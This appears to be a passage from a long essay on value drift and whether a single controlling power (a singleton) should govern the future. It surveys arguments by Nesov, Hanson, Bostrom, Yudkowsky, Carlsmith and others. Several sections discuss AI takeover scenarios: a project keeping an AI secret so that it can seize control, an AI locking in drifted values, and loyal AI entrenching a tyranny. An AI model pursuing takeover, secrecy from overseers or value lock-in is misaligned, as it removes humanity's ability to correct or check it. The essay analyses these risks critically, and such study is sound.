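He is right about the end state. If a conqueror imposed a way of life in an afternoon, and in another history people slid into the same one over thirty generations, anyone who objects to that way of life has the same reason to regret both outcomes. The speed can still matter for other reasons. Slow change gives people time to notice what they are losing, makes it more likely that some of the change came from thinking things over, and spares the people who would have suffered in the conquest. For these reasons, we can expect slow change to turn out better on average, but they don't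 make up for the loss when it turns out badly.

Some readers thought feasibility should matter more than Nesov allowed. One wrote that someone who wants to square the circle with ruler and compass should give up the wish after learning that it is impossible. Another said that being undisputed ruler of the universe would be wonderful, but that trying would be futile and probably counterproductive, and asked whether declining to try was also defeatist. The second reply is close to Hanson's reason for opposing world government. It is a good argument about what to do, but Nesov could accept it and still think drift is just as bad. People who regard drift as a loss would also still have a reason to keep looking for easier ways to prevent it.

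Other readers objected to the word "optimised". Nesov had said that a future shaped by different values would not be optimised, and so would be worse, more or less by definition. One commenter answered that nothing in the real world can be bad by definition. Nesov compared his claim to saying that a bucket holding twenty apples of at least 100 grams each must hold at least two kilograms. But a future can only be optimised according to some set of values, and another commenter observed that drift makes the future worse by the original values and better by the new ones.

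Nesov replied that by "our values" he meant a standard that stays the same whatever later people want. Anyone who judges the future has to use some standard, and we cannot use one we do not hold. This answers the charge that he was confused, but he shows only that drift involves some loss, which is less than he wanted to prove. Even a future with 99 per cent of the value it could have had is not optimised. The claim that the loss is enormous depends on Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile.

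### What the replies defend

The most popular reply to Nesov was that people want their values to change. One reader thought that ancestors who condemned lending at interest would have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work in a modern economy. He expected future people to have equally important insights, and hoped that human values would keep changing. Another reader said that living through future events would change his values, and that he approved of this now. He wanted decisions to be made by people who had seen what the future was like and thought about it, even if he could not be among them.

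Nesov could agree with most of this. He distinguished the standard itself from our current estimate of what it recommends. Another participant developed the idea by contrasting the values people hold now with all the values that arguments could persuade them to adopt. Our present opinions are like the first few digits produced by a long calculation, and learning more digits does not change the calculation. But if someone secretly swapped the calculation and left the known digits alone, nobody would notice until the next digits came out wrong.

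Anyone who judges drift by surveys of opinion could miss a worrying loss. Parents might teach their children all their moral rules but fail to pass on the sympathy that led people to those rules. The children would agree with their parents about slavery and theft, but go badly wrong on a new question, such as how to treat copied minds.

These replies defend learning and reflection well, but they do not cover selection or chance, which can change a society's values without anyone having a reason to change them. One reader suspected that Goertzel and Hanson were thinking of insight and would not endorse random drift. That seems fair to Goertzel but fits Hanson less well, because he was forecasting what competition would produce.

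A commenter reminded Nesov that puberty had already changed what he wanted, and asked whether he was worse off for valuing sex. We accept this change even though reflection did not cause it. But the adult who approves of it already has the new values, and descendants whom competition had stripped of every interest except work would presumably approve of themselves too. Most children also know that puberty is coming, and it leaves most of their other attachments in place.

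The other attempt was to value any future that its inhabitants like, provided that they came to like it through "honest" drift from where we are now. An empty world would satisfy this rule, since nobody there would dislike anything. The larger problem is that the rule depends on what "honest" means. If it means that people changed for reasons we could accept, the rule is another defence of reflection. If it covers any change without fraud or force, a future in which everyone contentedly repeats one experience would count as valuable. Some people may accept that, but they would have to say that contentment is all they care about.

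Another reader suspected that the two sides meant different things by "our values". The phrase might mean the values of educated people in modern Western countries, which Confucius or a medieval Muslim scholar would not have shared. Or it might mean values common to every civilisation so far, such as not stabbing someone who has just saved your life. On this reading, Goertzel and Hanson are relaxed about losing the first kind, Yudkowsky wants to protect the second, and both sides could be right. This would resolve much of the dispute with Goertzel. But Hanson doubts that anyone can identify a permanent core, and nothing in his forecast protects one if it exists, since a value that every civilisation has shared may still be a handicap under new conditions.

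### Attachment as a reason

Nesov's fixed standard raises the question of why our values should matter for a future we will not live in. People do care about what happens after they die. A commenter on Nesov's post argued that nobody would take $1,000 a year before their death if someone would then torture their family a minute after it. But caring about your family's pain is different from caring whether people in the year 5000 have a sense of humour.

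Samuel Scheffler's *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) gives a reason for caring about the second kind of thing. Scheffler thinks some of our strongest reasons for concern about future people come from what we already value and from a "conservative disposition" to preserve it, rather than from the duty to promote as much good as possible that philosophers often cite. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *2015 Lectures*, which the book grew out of, he argued that valuing something means being attached to it as well as believing it to be good, so that its loss would hurt and we see special reasons to look after it. For example, most people believe that many friendships are valuable but are attached only to their own.

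In her review of the book, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves describes the four kinds of reason he offers. Many of our activities would be worth less to us if humanity were about to end, so we have an interest in its survival. Many of us also love humanity and would grieve its destruction. We value singing, friendship and jokes, which would disappear if humanity did. Finally, he sees something like reciprocity between us and later generations, because their existence adds value to our lives and their lives depend on us.

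Scheffler was writing about the survival of humanity, but his view extends naturally to values. Hanson had asked whether someone who loves music should mind if it gave way to something else that was complex, difficult and expressive. Someone who only wants the world to contain as much value as possible should not mind if the replacement is as good, but someone attached to music has a reason to regret its loss anyway, just as we would regret losing a friend even if we gained another of equal merit. This gives a respectable defence of the partiality that Hanson diagnosed, since attachment to particular things is part of valuing anything.

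Scheffler did not think that reasons to conserve what we value always outweigh other reasons, and he stressed that we can conserve things while inventing new ones. He also wanted to sustain open-ended human creativity, which will produce values we do not expect. His view therefore supports handing on what we love as part of a culture that keeps changing, but gives little support to fixing every value in place.

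Greaves objects that he mainly describes how we care about the future, when the question was why we should. Telling someone who asks why they should worry about future generations that they love humanity doesn't help much, because they can then ask why they should love it. The same objection applies to value drift. Our attachment to music explains why losing it would be a loss for us, but it cannot show that a descendant attached to something else has made a mistake, or that the loss is astronomically large. People deeply attached to their native language may mourn its decline without believing that the future is worthless once the last speaker dies.

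### Whose values are close enough?

Yudkowsky wrote about the difference between human values and those of an AI that nobody had designed carefully. Carlsmith asks what happens if we apply the same reasoning to differences between humans. People have similar bodies and brains, but extremal Goodhart is a very general argument, with no exception for small differences between people.

Some of his own friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of wonderful experiences with no connection to reality. Yudkowsky includes both among his examples of futures that have lost all their value. If the friends still held these views after careful reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards they would be as dangerous as the paperclip maker, given enough power. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have much in common with negative utilitarians,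 who want only to minimise suffering, and the two groups may give to the same charities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might settle on slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure, and each might then regard the other's universe as wasted.

Carlsmith borrows an image from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split. Everyone agrees that stealing from the poor is wrong, because every system developed around cases like that. But taken to its extreme, one system leads to a universe of drugged, happy rats, and another to everyone singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

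Yudkowsky's own account of AI makes it hard to assume that reflection would bring people's values back into agreement. He argues that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but that nothing similar corrects a mind's goals. An AI that thinks hard about its values can therefore settle on any of many consistent answers. Carlsmith points out that human minds are also messy collections of impulses, which people try to reconcile in different ways. If reflection is unreliable for AIs because nothing guides it to the right answer, anyone who relies on it for humans has to explain what guides it in our case.

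Taken to its limit, the reasoning implies that each of us should distrust our own future self. Someone might read a book or fall in love and come out with slightly different values for no good reason. If any difference is fatal, the only safe ruler of the universe is that person as they are at this moment. Carlsmith is clear that neither he nor Yudkowsky believes this. He thinks plenty of people with that much power would create something far better than a universe of paperclips. But he argues that anyone who relies on the fragility of value has to explain where the reasoning stops.

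Anyone who says that a slight change in values over the next thousand years would ruin the future has to explain why the differences between living people have not already ruined it. Neighbours' values already differ more than values are likely to change in a single small step. The most general form of the fragility thesis implies that it would be a catastrophe for almost anyone but yourself to shape the future, even with no drift.

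A defender can answer that people's values would mostly converge if they knew more and reflected longer. Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition relies on at least some convergence. Carlsmith calls the claim convenient and so far undefended, though it could be true. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion to Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, argues that people can hit a narrow target when they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because designers were trying to build them. Descendants who wanted the best future and were free to pursue it might likewise achieve it, but competition may select for people who want something else. Of the claims a defender could add, convergence suits Nesov's side best, because it would explain why human disagreement is tolerable and selection is not. It is also an empirical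 claim that nobody has tested at anything like the required scale.

We could also drop the assumption that somebody will pursue one set of values to an extreme. We live among people whose values differ from ours, and this works partly because none of them can rearrange the galaxy. To Carlsmith, this makes the problem look more like one of the balance of power than of values. A commenter on his essay added that if every newcomer with different values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us. He doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, even though his share of power would be ten times larger.

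A balance of power does not guarantee safety. A world divided among makers of paperclips, staples and drawing pins would have no place for people, though it might be slightly more varied than one full of paperclips. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, but do not need to rule. Accepting this weakens the case against drift, because it implies that a future with many centres of power may survive a good deal of change in values, while small errors are most dangerous in a single all-powerful agent whose values are slightly wrong.

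The defender could also keep the claim about missing values and drop the claim about small differences. Most people want some mixture of joy, company, knowledge and variety, even if they would mix them differently. On this view, a mind with no interest in variety or experience would threaten our future in a way that other living humans do not, and our descendants could change a great deal before they posed the same threat. This is the most defensible version of the fragility claim, and it fits Yudkowsky's original examples. But it gives up Nesov's quick inference from any change in values to the loss of the future. A defender would have to name a value that we cannot do without and show that competition is likely to remove it.

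## The case for one power that controls how values change

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) suggested that competition might remove two values, consciousness and enjoyment. He argued that if competition does lead to this, only a singleton could prevent their loss.

He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will go on giving us good things because it has already given us minds, language and rising prosperity. He pointed out that some of this progress may have been luck. We would see a long record of success however rare such luck was, because planets where life failed early have no observers. And even if progress so far was close to inevitable, that doesn't guarantee it will continue.

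### How competition might empty the world

Bostrom's first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins with ems, which he calls uploads. They copy themselves freely, and researchers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. An em that works as an accountant no longer needs to know arithmetic, because it can rent an arithmetic module. Later it rents a language module, and finally it hires an executive module to read its goals and manage its affairs. Ems that insist on doing their own thinking slowly lose business to those that outsource it.

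In the end there may be no complete minds left, only modules trading with one another. Bostrom compares such systems to companies and states, which are complex and capable but, most people think, have no feelings of their own. Companies and states today at least contain people who benefit from what they do. A society made up only of trading modules could be richer and cleverer than ours but contain no one who is conscious. Bostrom would not mind machines replacing biological humans if the machines were conscious. He also admits that human-sized minds might be the most efficient grouping, for example if a mathematics module works well only with a language module made to fit it.

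The workers in his other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", stay conscious. But humour, sex, games and friendship became part of human life because they were useful to our ancestors, and they may not be useful to ems. The work that pays best might be endless drudgery aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

These worlds seem remote partly because people today do not try to have as many descendants as they can. A man who wanted to would donate to sperm banks as often as possible. Bostrom thinks this restraint is temporary, because our desires have not yet adapted to contraception and wealth. Human children also take about fifteen years to mature, whereas an em could immediately make a copy that was ready to work. If an em and all its copies each made one copy a week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion of them after a year. No economy grows that fast, so average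 income would fall towards subsistence, leaving little to spend on anything but work.

Play and art might survive as signals. Only a healthy peacock can sustain a large tail, and people may tell jokes or write poetry partly to show what they are capable of. Bostrom thinks it would be unwise to rely on this. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and emulated minds need no mates. Lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches, and future agents might pay an auditor to inspect their minds. Some displays are also worth little in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

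### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they remain conscious and spend part of what they have on things worth enjoying for their own sake. Fitness-maximisers spend everything on growing or multiplying. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some future agents will be fitness-maximisers.
2. If nobody intervenes, fitness-maximisers will grow faster than eudaemonic agents.
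3. The agents that grow faster will end up with almost all resources.
4. This would be a disaster even if some eudaemonic agents survived.
5. Only two things could prevent it: stopping harmful fitness-maximisers from arising, or changing what selection rewards so that eudaemonic agents can hold their own.
6. Nobody can reliably stop fitness-maximisers from arising.
7. A power with rivals cannot change what selection rewards for long, because this makes it less productive and its rivals overtake it.
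8. A singleton has no rivals.

The conclusion that only a singleton can prevent the disaster assumes, among other things, that fitness-maximisers would grow faster, which Bostrom does not claim. That depends on the fitness landscape, meaning which traits help agents survive and multiply under given conditions, and he thought we had no strong reason to believe either way. If conscious minds work better than unconscious ones, or if people who enjoy life are more inventive, competition will preserve what he wants to protect without a singleton, even if the rest of the argument is correct.

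A small difference in growth rates would eventually leave eudaemonic agents with a tiny share of all wealth. Suppose they and the fitness-maximisers start with equal wealth. The fitness-maximisers' wealth grows by 5 per cent a year, and the eudaemonic agents' grows by 4.5 per cent because they spend a tenth of their income on enjoying themselves. After 1,000 years, the eudaemonic agents own less than 1 per cent of the total, although they are far richer than when they began. Bostrom calls this a disaster because the fitness-maximisers have taken space, matter and sunlight that could have supported worthwhile lives. Hanson's "ancients" would be in a similar position, but he expected the rest of the wealth to belong to descendants with lives of their own, whereas Bostrom imagined that it might belong to joyless workers or to nobody at all.

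It would be hard to stop fitness-maximisers from arising. Ems could catch random errors by checking every copy against the original, but minds also change as they learn, improve themselves and combine with others. Bostrom suggests that an em could appoint a copy of its earlier self to reverse any changes it would not have approved of, though he doubts that anyone could foresee every case. Ruling out all such changes might mean banning experiment and self-improvement, which would produce a static society. A ban would also come too late, because some people alive now would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could.

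The remaining option is to change what selection rewards, which Bostrom would do with taxes rather than bans. Suppose an em earns 120 if it outsources most of its mind and 100 if it doesn't. A tax of 10 on outsourcing and a subsidy of 10 for not outsourcing would leave it with 110 either way. Ems would still outsource jobs where the gain was larger. Not everyone would have to be eudaemonic. Unconscious robots could make everybody richer, provided they did not crowd out the agents whose lives matter.

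Bostrom gives several reasons why people who value eudaemonic lives could fail to pay for them without a government's help. Fitness-maximisers might steal from the others or get laws passed in their own favour. Some eudaemonic agents would have children who did not share their tastes, and there might be too few converts from the other side to replace them. And even if a million people wanted such lives to exist in the distant future, each might leave it to the others to pay.

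The tax also has to apply everywhere. If one country adopts it and its neighbour does not, the neighbour's economy grows faster, and the selection that the first country had stopped among its citizens resumes among countries. A government that foresaw this might abandon the policy before it had lost anything. Bostrom thinks eudaemonic agents might instead survive a war by joining the winning side, if its members permanently committed to protecting one another. But the winning alliance would then be a singleton, and creating one without the war would have been less destructive.

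The claim about rivals is too strong. A country that gave up a fifth of its growth would soon fall behind, but one that gave up a thousandth might last a very long time, especially if defending territory is easier than seizing it. Bostrom also counts a stable alliance or a self-enforcing moral code as a singleton, so his conclusion rules out less than it appears to. He discusses the dangers of singletons elsewhere, and warns in this paper that one might become a permanent global tyranny. He says that whether anyone should work towards one now is a separate question.

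### Yudkowsky's case against many powers

In November 2008, Hanson warned that treating a new technology as a race for total victory could start the conflict people feared. Yudkowsky replied the next day with *Singletons Rule OK*, which called the future without a singleton the "obviously abhorrent" one. He argued that if many agents can attack one another, they have to spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence. If nobody enforces property rights in space, they will race to claim it and use up the resources they find, until most agents do little except seize territory and send out seeds to seize more. Yudkowsky took this space scenario from Hanson's own work on colonisation, and could not understand why Hanson was more alarmed by singletons.

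Yudkowsky also argued that, to protect victims, any future that prevents slavery or child abuse needs a way to stop people from doing certain things with their computers. Otherwise, the mental descendant of a serial killer could own a star system full of captive minds and defend it against rescuers.

A reader replied that a hundred concerned neighbours could point lasers at the killer and make demands. Yudkowsky asked how they would know what was going on inside, and the reader suggested that a healthy society could require everyone to account for the resources they used. Carl Shulman, who also wrote guest posts for the debate, thought evolved replicators would not make sacrifices to punish abusers who did them no harm. He added that a shared moral code able to defend itself would also count as a singleton. The reader answered that if the word covered that much, we already live in one and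 nobody objects. This is a fair complaint about the term, but today's laws and norms could not stop someone from holding minds captive in the way Yudkowsky imagined.

Yudkowsky's conclusion was weaker than his title. He said that a good future needs "certain stable global properties", whether or not it has a singleton. An AI could provide them if one project gained an overwhelming lead. If that proved impossible, he would try to have ems set up a shared constitutional system under majority control.

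Another reader feared any government with absolute power, citing Lord Acton's dictum that power corrupts. Yudkowsky replied that "Acton is for humans". An AI would have the tendencies its design gave it, which need not include the human weakness for power. But he agreed that trusting the people who set it up was not a simple problem. An AI that isn't corrupt can also be dangerous if it faithfully pursues the wrong goal.

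In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from December 2008, Yudkowsky described what he thought would normally happen to an AI built without deep understanding. It improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift as it does so. Once it is clever enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its values, it freezes whatever values it has by then. The result is value lock-in, with a drifted set of values in control. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could modify itself a billion times without changing its goals. Testing would not be enough to ensure this, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of a mistake each time would leave about a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistake.

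He insisted that the makers should give the AI a procedure for finding out what humanity would want on reflection, not their own opinions, such as libertarianism or socialism. He personally hoped the AI would set up better background rules than the present ones, which include ageing and death, then fade from view and disappear when nobody needed it. But he considered himself barred from programming even this hope into the AI.

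### Coherent extrapolated volition

The procedure he had in mind was coherent extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains it with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this would not simply hand him box A. Fred's extrapolated volition is what he would ask for if he knew more, which in this case is box B.

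The AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, the AI should follow that hope. It should also predict how people would influence one another as they matured, since nobody forms moral views alone. It would then act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed, and leave options open where the future depends on choices people have not yet made.

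A strong and clear preference among 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60 per cent, so agreement here is not the same as a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to find it easier to prevent things than to bring them about, especially when its predictions were uncertain or its conclusions would baffle people today. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Within days he had second thoughts about including such rules from the start, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design with something better.

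He saw that first design as a way to ask people what they wanted next. The answer might be an improved version of the same procedure, a constitution, or no AI, in which case the first AI would shut itself down. It would also stop if human wishes proved too chaotic to predict. The programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's.

This proposal would leave a lot of room for today's values to change. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on the proposal, gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle. An AI that extrapolated their wishes might have found objections they had not thought of. The proposal is therefore meant to keep the changes people would make through learning and reflection, without leaving their values to selection or chance. Most of Nesov's critics wanted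 to keep the same kind of changes.

One reader of the 2008 posts thought the proposal would still restrict values too much. He thought competition between groups had been good at producing new values, and that replacing several workable systems with their average made no sense. The proposal would give up competition as a way of testing values, though it would not average them. Whether that is a loss depends on whether groups with better values have tended to win.

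The proposal also assumes that people would agree on some important matters. Arbital's page contrasts pizza toppings, on which people may differ forever, with being turned into paperclips, which almost nobody wants. The AI should prevent the second and not interfere with the first. This is reassuring about extinction but gives less guidance on intermediate cases, such as whether people may create minds that enjoy endless work. Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable definitions of "volition" might lead to different final answers. If so, programmers with no extra vote could still decide the outcome by choosing the definition.

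It is also unclear whose wishes should count. Arbital's page favours counting everyone now alive, because this is a simple group that people could agree on in advance. A commenter replied that the rich might prefer to weight people by their present influence, traditionalists might include the dead, and parents of many children might include future generations. Weighting everyone equally would also greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who could refuse to cooperate.

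Giving everyone a voice is also risky. The page describes a hypothetical case in which 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, would happily own artificial minds as slaves. As a safeguard, the AI could use the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to decide whether to accept the result. If it rejected the result, it would try again without those parts of anyone's will that would ignore other people if given unchecked power. If it rejected the second result too, it would shut down. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it would give the contributors a veto that the original proposal had denied them.

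A small minority could do just as much harm under the wrong bargaining rules. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the problem. Suppose negotiators know that, if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random will become dictator. Ninety-nine per cent of people would create a future worth +1 to everyone else, but 1 per cent want a hell worth −100. The expected value of failing to agree is then

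0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Since this is below zero, the majority would be better off giving the minority all the resources in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky accepted this as a decisive reason against that rule. He added that humans at their present level of intelligence probably should not attempt coherent extrapolated volition, no matter how long they deliberated.

Arbital had already ruled out this procedure as the goal of a first advanced AI. It recommends starting with a system that performs a limited task and removes the immediate danger, and using the full procedure only later. In the meantime, everyone else would have to trust whoever controlled the first system to carry out the rest of the plan. They could agree on checks and balances beforehand, but the procedure itself would not yet be in place to protect them.

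### Keeping options open and keeping up

Shulman added an argument that doesn't depend on a detailed plan for what a singleton should do. We may be badly wrong about morality, and a singleton can dissolve itself if people later decide that it was a mistake. A wave of colonising replicators cannot be recalled, because if the probes leave at close to the speed of light, nothing sent after them a century later will catch them.

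This is a strong reason to delay irreversible colonisation, but it supports only a singleton that remains willing to dissolve. In the 2005 note that defines the term, Bostrom thought surveillance and mind control might make a singleton stable forever. He suggested elsewhere that a singleton could postpone colonisation until it could make all its settlers, and their descendants, want to obey its basic laws. That would prevent a race into space but make the singleton much harder to undo. Colonisation could then be irreversible with or without a singleton, and the choice would depend on how likely mistakes were to be corrected in each case before colonisation spread.

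Shulman's argument also depends on colonists evolving into something we would regret. The reader who brought up lasers doubted that they would have enough generations, because a population that keeps doubling needs only about 73 doublings to reach 10²², roughly one member for each star in the observable universe. But selection can also act on differences that already exist among the first settlers. If some of them care only about expanding, they can claim most of the stars by leaving sooner and never stopping.

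Wei Dai, a regular LessWrong contributor, made another argument for a singleton in the discussion under his post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013). (MIRI is the later name of the Singularity Institute, and FAI stands for friendly AI.) He supposed that AI advances in spurts, with new designs each time, rather than in the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky described. Methods for controlling one design may not work on the next, so careful people have to pause after each advance to develop new methods. People who care mainly about the near future, or who think their values are easy to put into a machine, do not pause. His examples of such simple values were filling the universe with pleasure and maximising "complexity".

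AIs are easy to copy, so even a short delay by careful people could let the less careful take over much of the economy. If careful people lost 5 per cent of their share at each advance, they would have about 36 per cent of their original share after 20 advances. Wei Dai thought that secure property rights on Earth would not solve this, because most new wealth would go to uncontrolled AIs or to AIs with simple values. He concluded that only a singleton could prevent the loss.

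Wei Dai's argument, unlike Bostrom's, doesn't require joy or consciousness to take a lot of resources. An AI with human values might work as well as any other once built, but still arrive too late. The argument is therefore a problem for people who expect human values to do well under competition in the long run.

Another participant replied that singletons and value drift were "mostly orthogonal". He thought the problem was how to pass on values that are hard to write down, and that better methods of control might solve it without a world power. He granted that a singleton could help by slowing AI down, but said it could help in the same way with biology, physics or explosives. Wei Dai answered he could not see how research on control would speed up enough to keep pace. The lag he described is a good reason to invest in that research and to slow deployment. It supports a singleton only if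 the lag stays large and nothing weaker can slow everyone down.

### Why others might call it war

Hanson objected that an AI like the one Yudkowsky proposed, which follows humanity's considered wishes, would still express its makers' preference for that procedure. Similarly, a man may love Suzy, any woman who is kind and funny, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects, but in each case the love is his. Hanson said many people would see the attempt to put such an AI in charge as "an act of war against them" rather than a gift.

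Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes it all, even though both are doing what they prefer. He said that Hanson's reasoning would make George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. Yudkowsky is right about the moral difference. But outsiders would have to believe that the AI's makers were sincere and could build what they promised. A fair plan alone is not enough reason to believe either.

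If a company announced that its AI would one day rule the world, rivals might attack it even if the AI was never going to work. Hanson compared such a project to a person who shows that he means to squash an ant and badly underestimates what the ant can do in return. In the same debate, he noted that if an AI's rise took two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard-of. Secrecy might protect the project, but it would make its claim to act for everyone much harder to believe.

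Hanson thought taking control could be justified in some circumstances. He imagined a dozen people around a ring that would make its first wearer all-powerful. If he thought that no deal was possible and that he would use the ring better than whoever would otherwise take it, he would grab it, knowing that the others might reasonably kill him first. He also said it was not obvious that we should refuse a singleton if we could choose what kind to have. He approved of Yudkowsky working on such plans, and complained mainly that a sudden takeover was too unlikely to deserve so much attention.

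His objection is therefore much stronger against a single project that seizes power than against a singleton that grows out of agreement. Bostrom thought that international politics might gradually produce such a singleton, perhaps after disasters had shown the harm a divided world does. Wei Dai doubted that humanity was strategic enough to manage this before values had drifted a long way or space colonisation had made a singleton unachievable.

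## The case against one controlling power

### Racing for total victory

In late November 2008, Yudkowsky described what might happen if one country had working ems a day before its rivals. With advanced nanotechnology, the country might speed them up a millionfold within two hours. It could publish the method, but only if it trusted every partner not to be hiding a faster method. Carl Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the discovery in private hands.

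In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson (2008) replied that people can treat almost any new technology as a war, because some always gain more from it than others. He worried about total war, in which one side believes the other will settle for nothing less than complete victory. A country that believes this may refuse to cooperate, suppress dissent at home, and put everything it has into growing and fighting. Once one powerful group thinks this way, the others may have to as well, so expecting a total war can bring it about. Such a group might spend decades building up its economy and turn to weapons only at the end.

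Hanson pointed out that most conflicts today take place within a system of law and property, where winners rarely use their gains to hurt the losers much. An em company could sell its workers' labour, pay its shareholders and depend on other companies for chips and power. He also thought that governments judge technological races badly, wasting fortunes on races they could not win and exaggerating both the advantage of coming first and the harm of letting someone else win.

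Yudkowsky objected to the word "war". A technology might let one group take everything, but he thought the result would depend on who that group was. An AI with no concern for people might value trading with us at 10 and taking over the universe at 1,000, so it would take over. Another AI with the same opportunity might leave everyone free to live as they liked.

He also argued that expectations matter only under certain conditions. If progress is smooth, nobody can dominate even if everyone keeps secrets. If it is steeper, a secretive leader can pull ahead permanently, but sharing discoveries keeps the contest even. If progress comes in sudden large jumps, whoever makes the next discovery may be able to take over even after years of sharing. Fear of a winner can therefore create one only in the second case. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology probably fit that case but that AI would advance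 in jumps.

This answer works for people who know whether progress will be smooth or will jump, but they may not know until it is too late. If progress is smooth but two countries both expect a jump, each has a reason to sabotage the other's laboratories, and they could fight over an advantage that doesn't exist. Hanson's warning is sound in that situation, but it would not help anyone facing a real jump. He accepted that someone might show that AI was such a case, but said he was still waiting for the argument.

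Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do if he came to believe in sudden jumps. Hanson said that in a total war he would fight for himself, or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky thought this gave up too soon, and that Hanson should look for ways to avoid the war, such as regulations to slow AI down while people enhanced their own minds. Hanson then said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition, but still considered a plan to take over the world a declaration of war on it. Yudkowsky replied that he cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket.

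Six days after his original post, Hanson described a gentler way to compete. In the board game Imperial, the players are bankers who lend to the great powers of the First World War. A banker whose country is threatened can fight the attacker or buy control of it. Rival AI projects could likewise buy shares in one another, so the losers would profit if the winner did. This would make the race less intense if the winner still had to obey the law, but it would give little protection against a winner that could ignore its shareholders.

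### When the only government goes bad

Bostrom accepts that creating a singleton by force could do harm while others have the power to resist, although he adds that trying to prevent one could do harm too. He also says that if a singleton turned out badly, so would the whole of civilisation, and the singleton would face none of the pressures that a state faces today when it ruins its economy. That state's people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, reformers can point to places that are doing better, and new technology reaches it from abroad.

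In an essay for the Cato Institute, the law professor Ilya Somin objects to world government mainly because the people it harmed could not "vote with their feet" by emigrating. He also expects ordinary voting to work worse at that scale, because voters would know even less about what their government was doing than they do now.

A calculation shows why losing outside pressure matters. Suppose that any government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny in each decade. If there are many states and outside pressure ends a typical tyranny after fifty years, about 5 per cent of states will be tyrannies at any time. If there is only one government and nothing can end its tyranny, the chance that everyone lives under tyranny reaches about 40 per cent after 500 years and keeps rising. To bring that down to half a per cent, the risk in each decade would have to fall to one in 10,000. The calculation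 leaves out the chance that rival states destroy one another, or that a tyranny conquers the rest, so it does not settle which world is safer. But it shows that a single controlling power has to be far more reliable than an ordinary government to be as safe as a group of them.

Tyrannies may also collapse from within. In a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if it can find successors who still believe in it. While free countries exist, the state has to let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously behind, and what the leaders learn tends to destroy their belief. Caplan concluded that the great political danger was movement towards world government, which would remove the free countries, and that the great technological danger was anything that solved the problem of succession.

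AI might prevent a regime from changing when new leaders take over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a regime could make its AI supporters permanently loyal far more easily than its human ones, and might even be able to store and copy itself in full. An exact copy of a loyal AI official would not have had separate experiences that could give it doubts, as a dictator's heir might after studying abroad.

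Bostrom replies that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies within its borders. People could move between them, and each could learn from the others' mistakes. He also warns against picturing every singleton as a large human bureaucracy, rigid and always extending its powers. These are good reasons to prefer some designs to others. But the variety would last only as long as the singleton allowed it, and a singleton that had gone bad would have strong reason to close the internal borders. A constitution could give the regions their own means of defence, but if they could use them to defeat the centre, the centre would no longer be a singleton.

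### Staying at home

Hanson also fears a world government that its citizens like. In Lantz's paraphrase, he says people could have ten times as much energy as they do now if they had not turned away from nuclear power, and he fears they will turn away from space in the same way. He expects that once a civilisation sends colonists to another star, it will fill the nearest million galaxies over the following billion years. Sending colonists would also end the era in which everyone could discuss together which changes to allow.

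*The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* explains why a government might refuse to allow interstellar colonies. Suppose a few centuries from now a world government limits population growth, restrains economic competition and keeps values from drifting, and most people approve. An independent colony could drop all these rules. Its population might explode, its industries might undercut those at home, and its values might drift wherever competition took them. The government could not run the colony from Earth, because an exchange of messages with a star 25 light years away takes fifty years. Giving the colonists an equal part in government would slow every decision to the same pace.

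The rules would also have to hold everywhere. If one colony in a thousand escapes and keeps expanding, its descendants will eventually outnumber everyone who obeyed. Preventing this gets harder as colonies become more numerous and further apart. A government that took value drift seriously would therefore be tempted to ban colonies beyond a manageable distance. Hanson thinks a ban would put our descendants at a great disadvantage if they ever met an expanding alien civilisation. But he expects that meeting to be about a billion years away, too distant to worry most governments.

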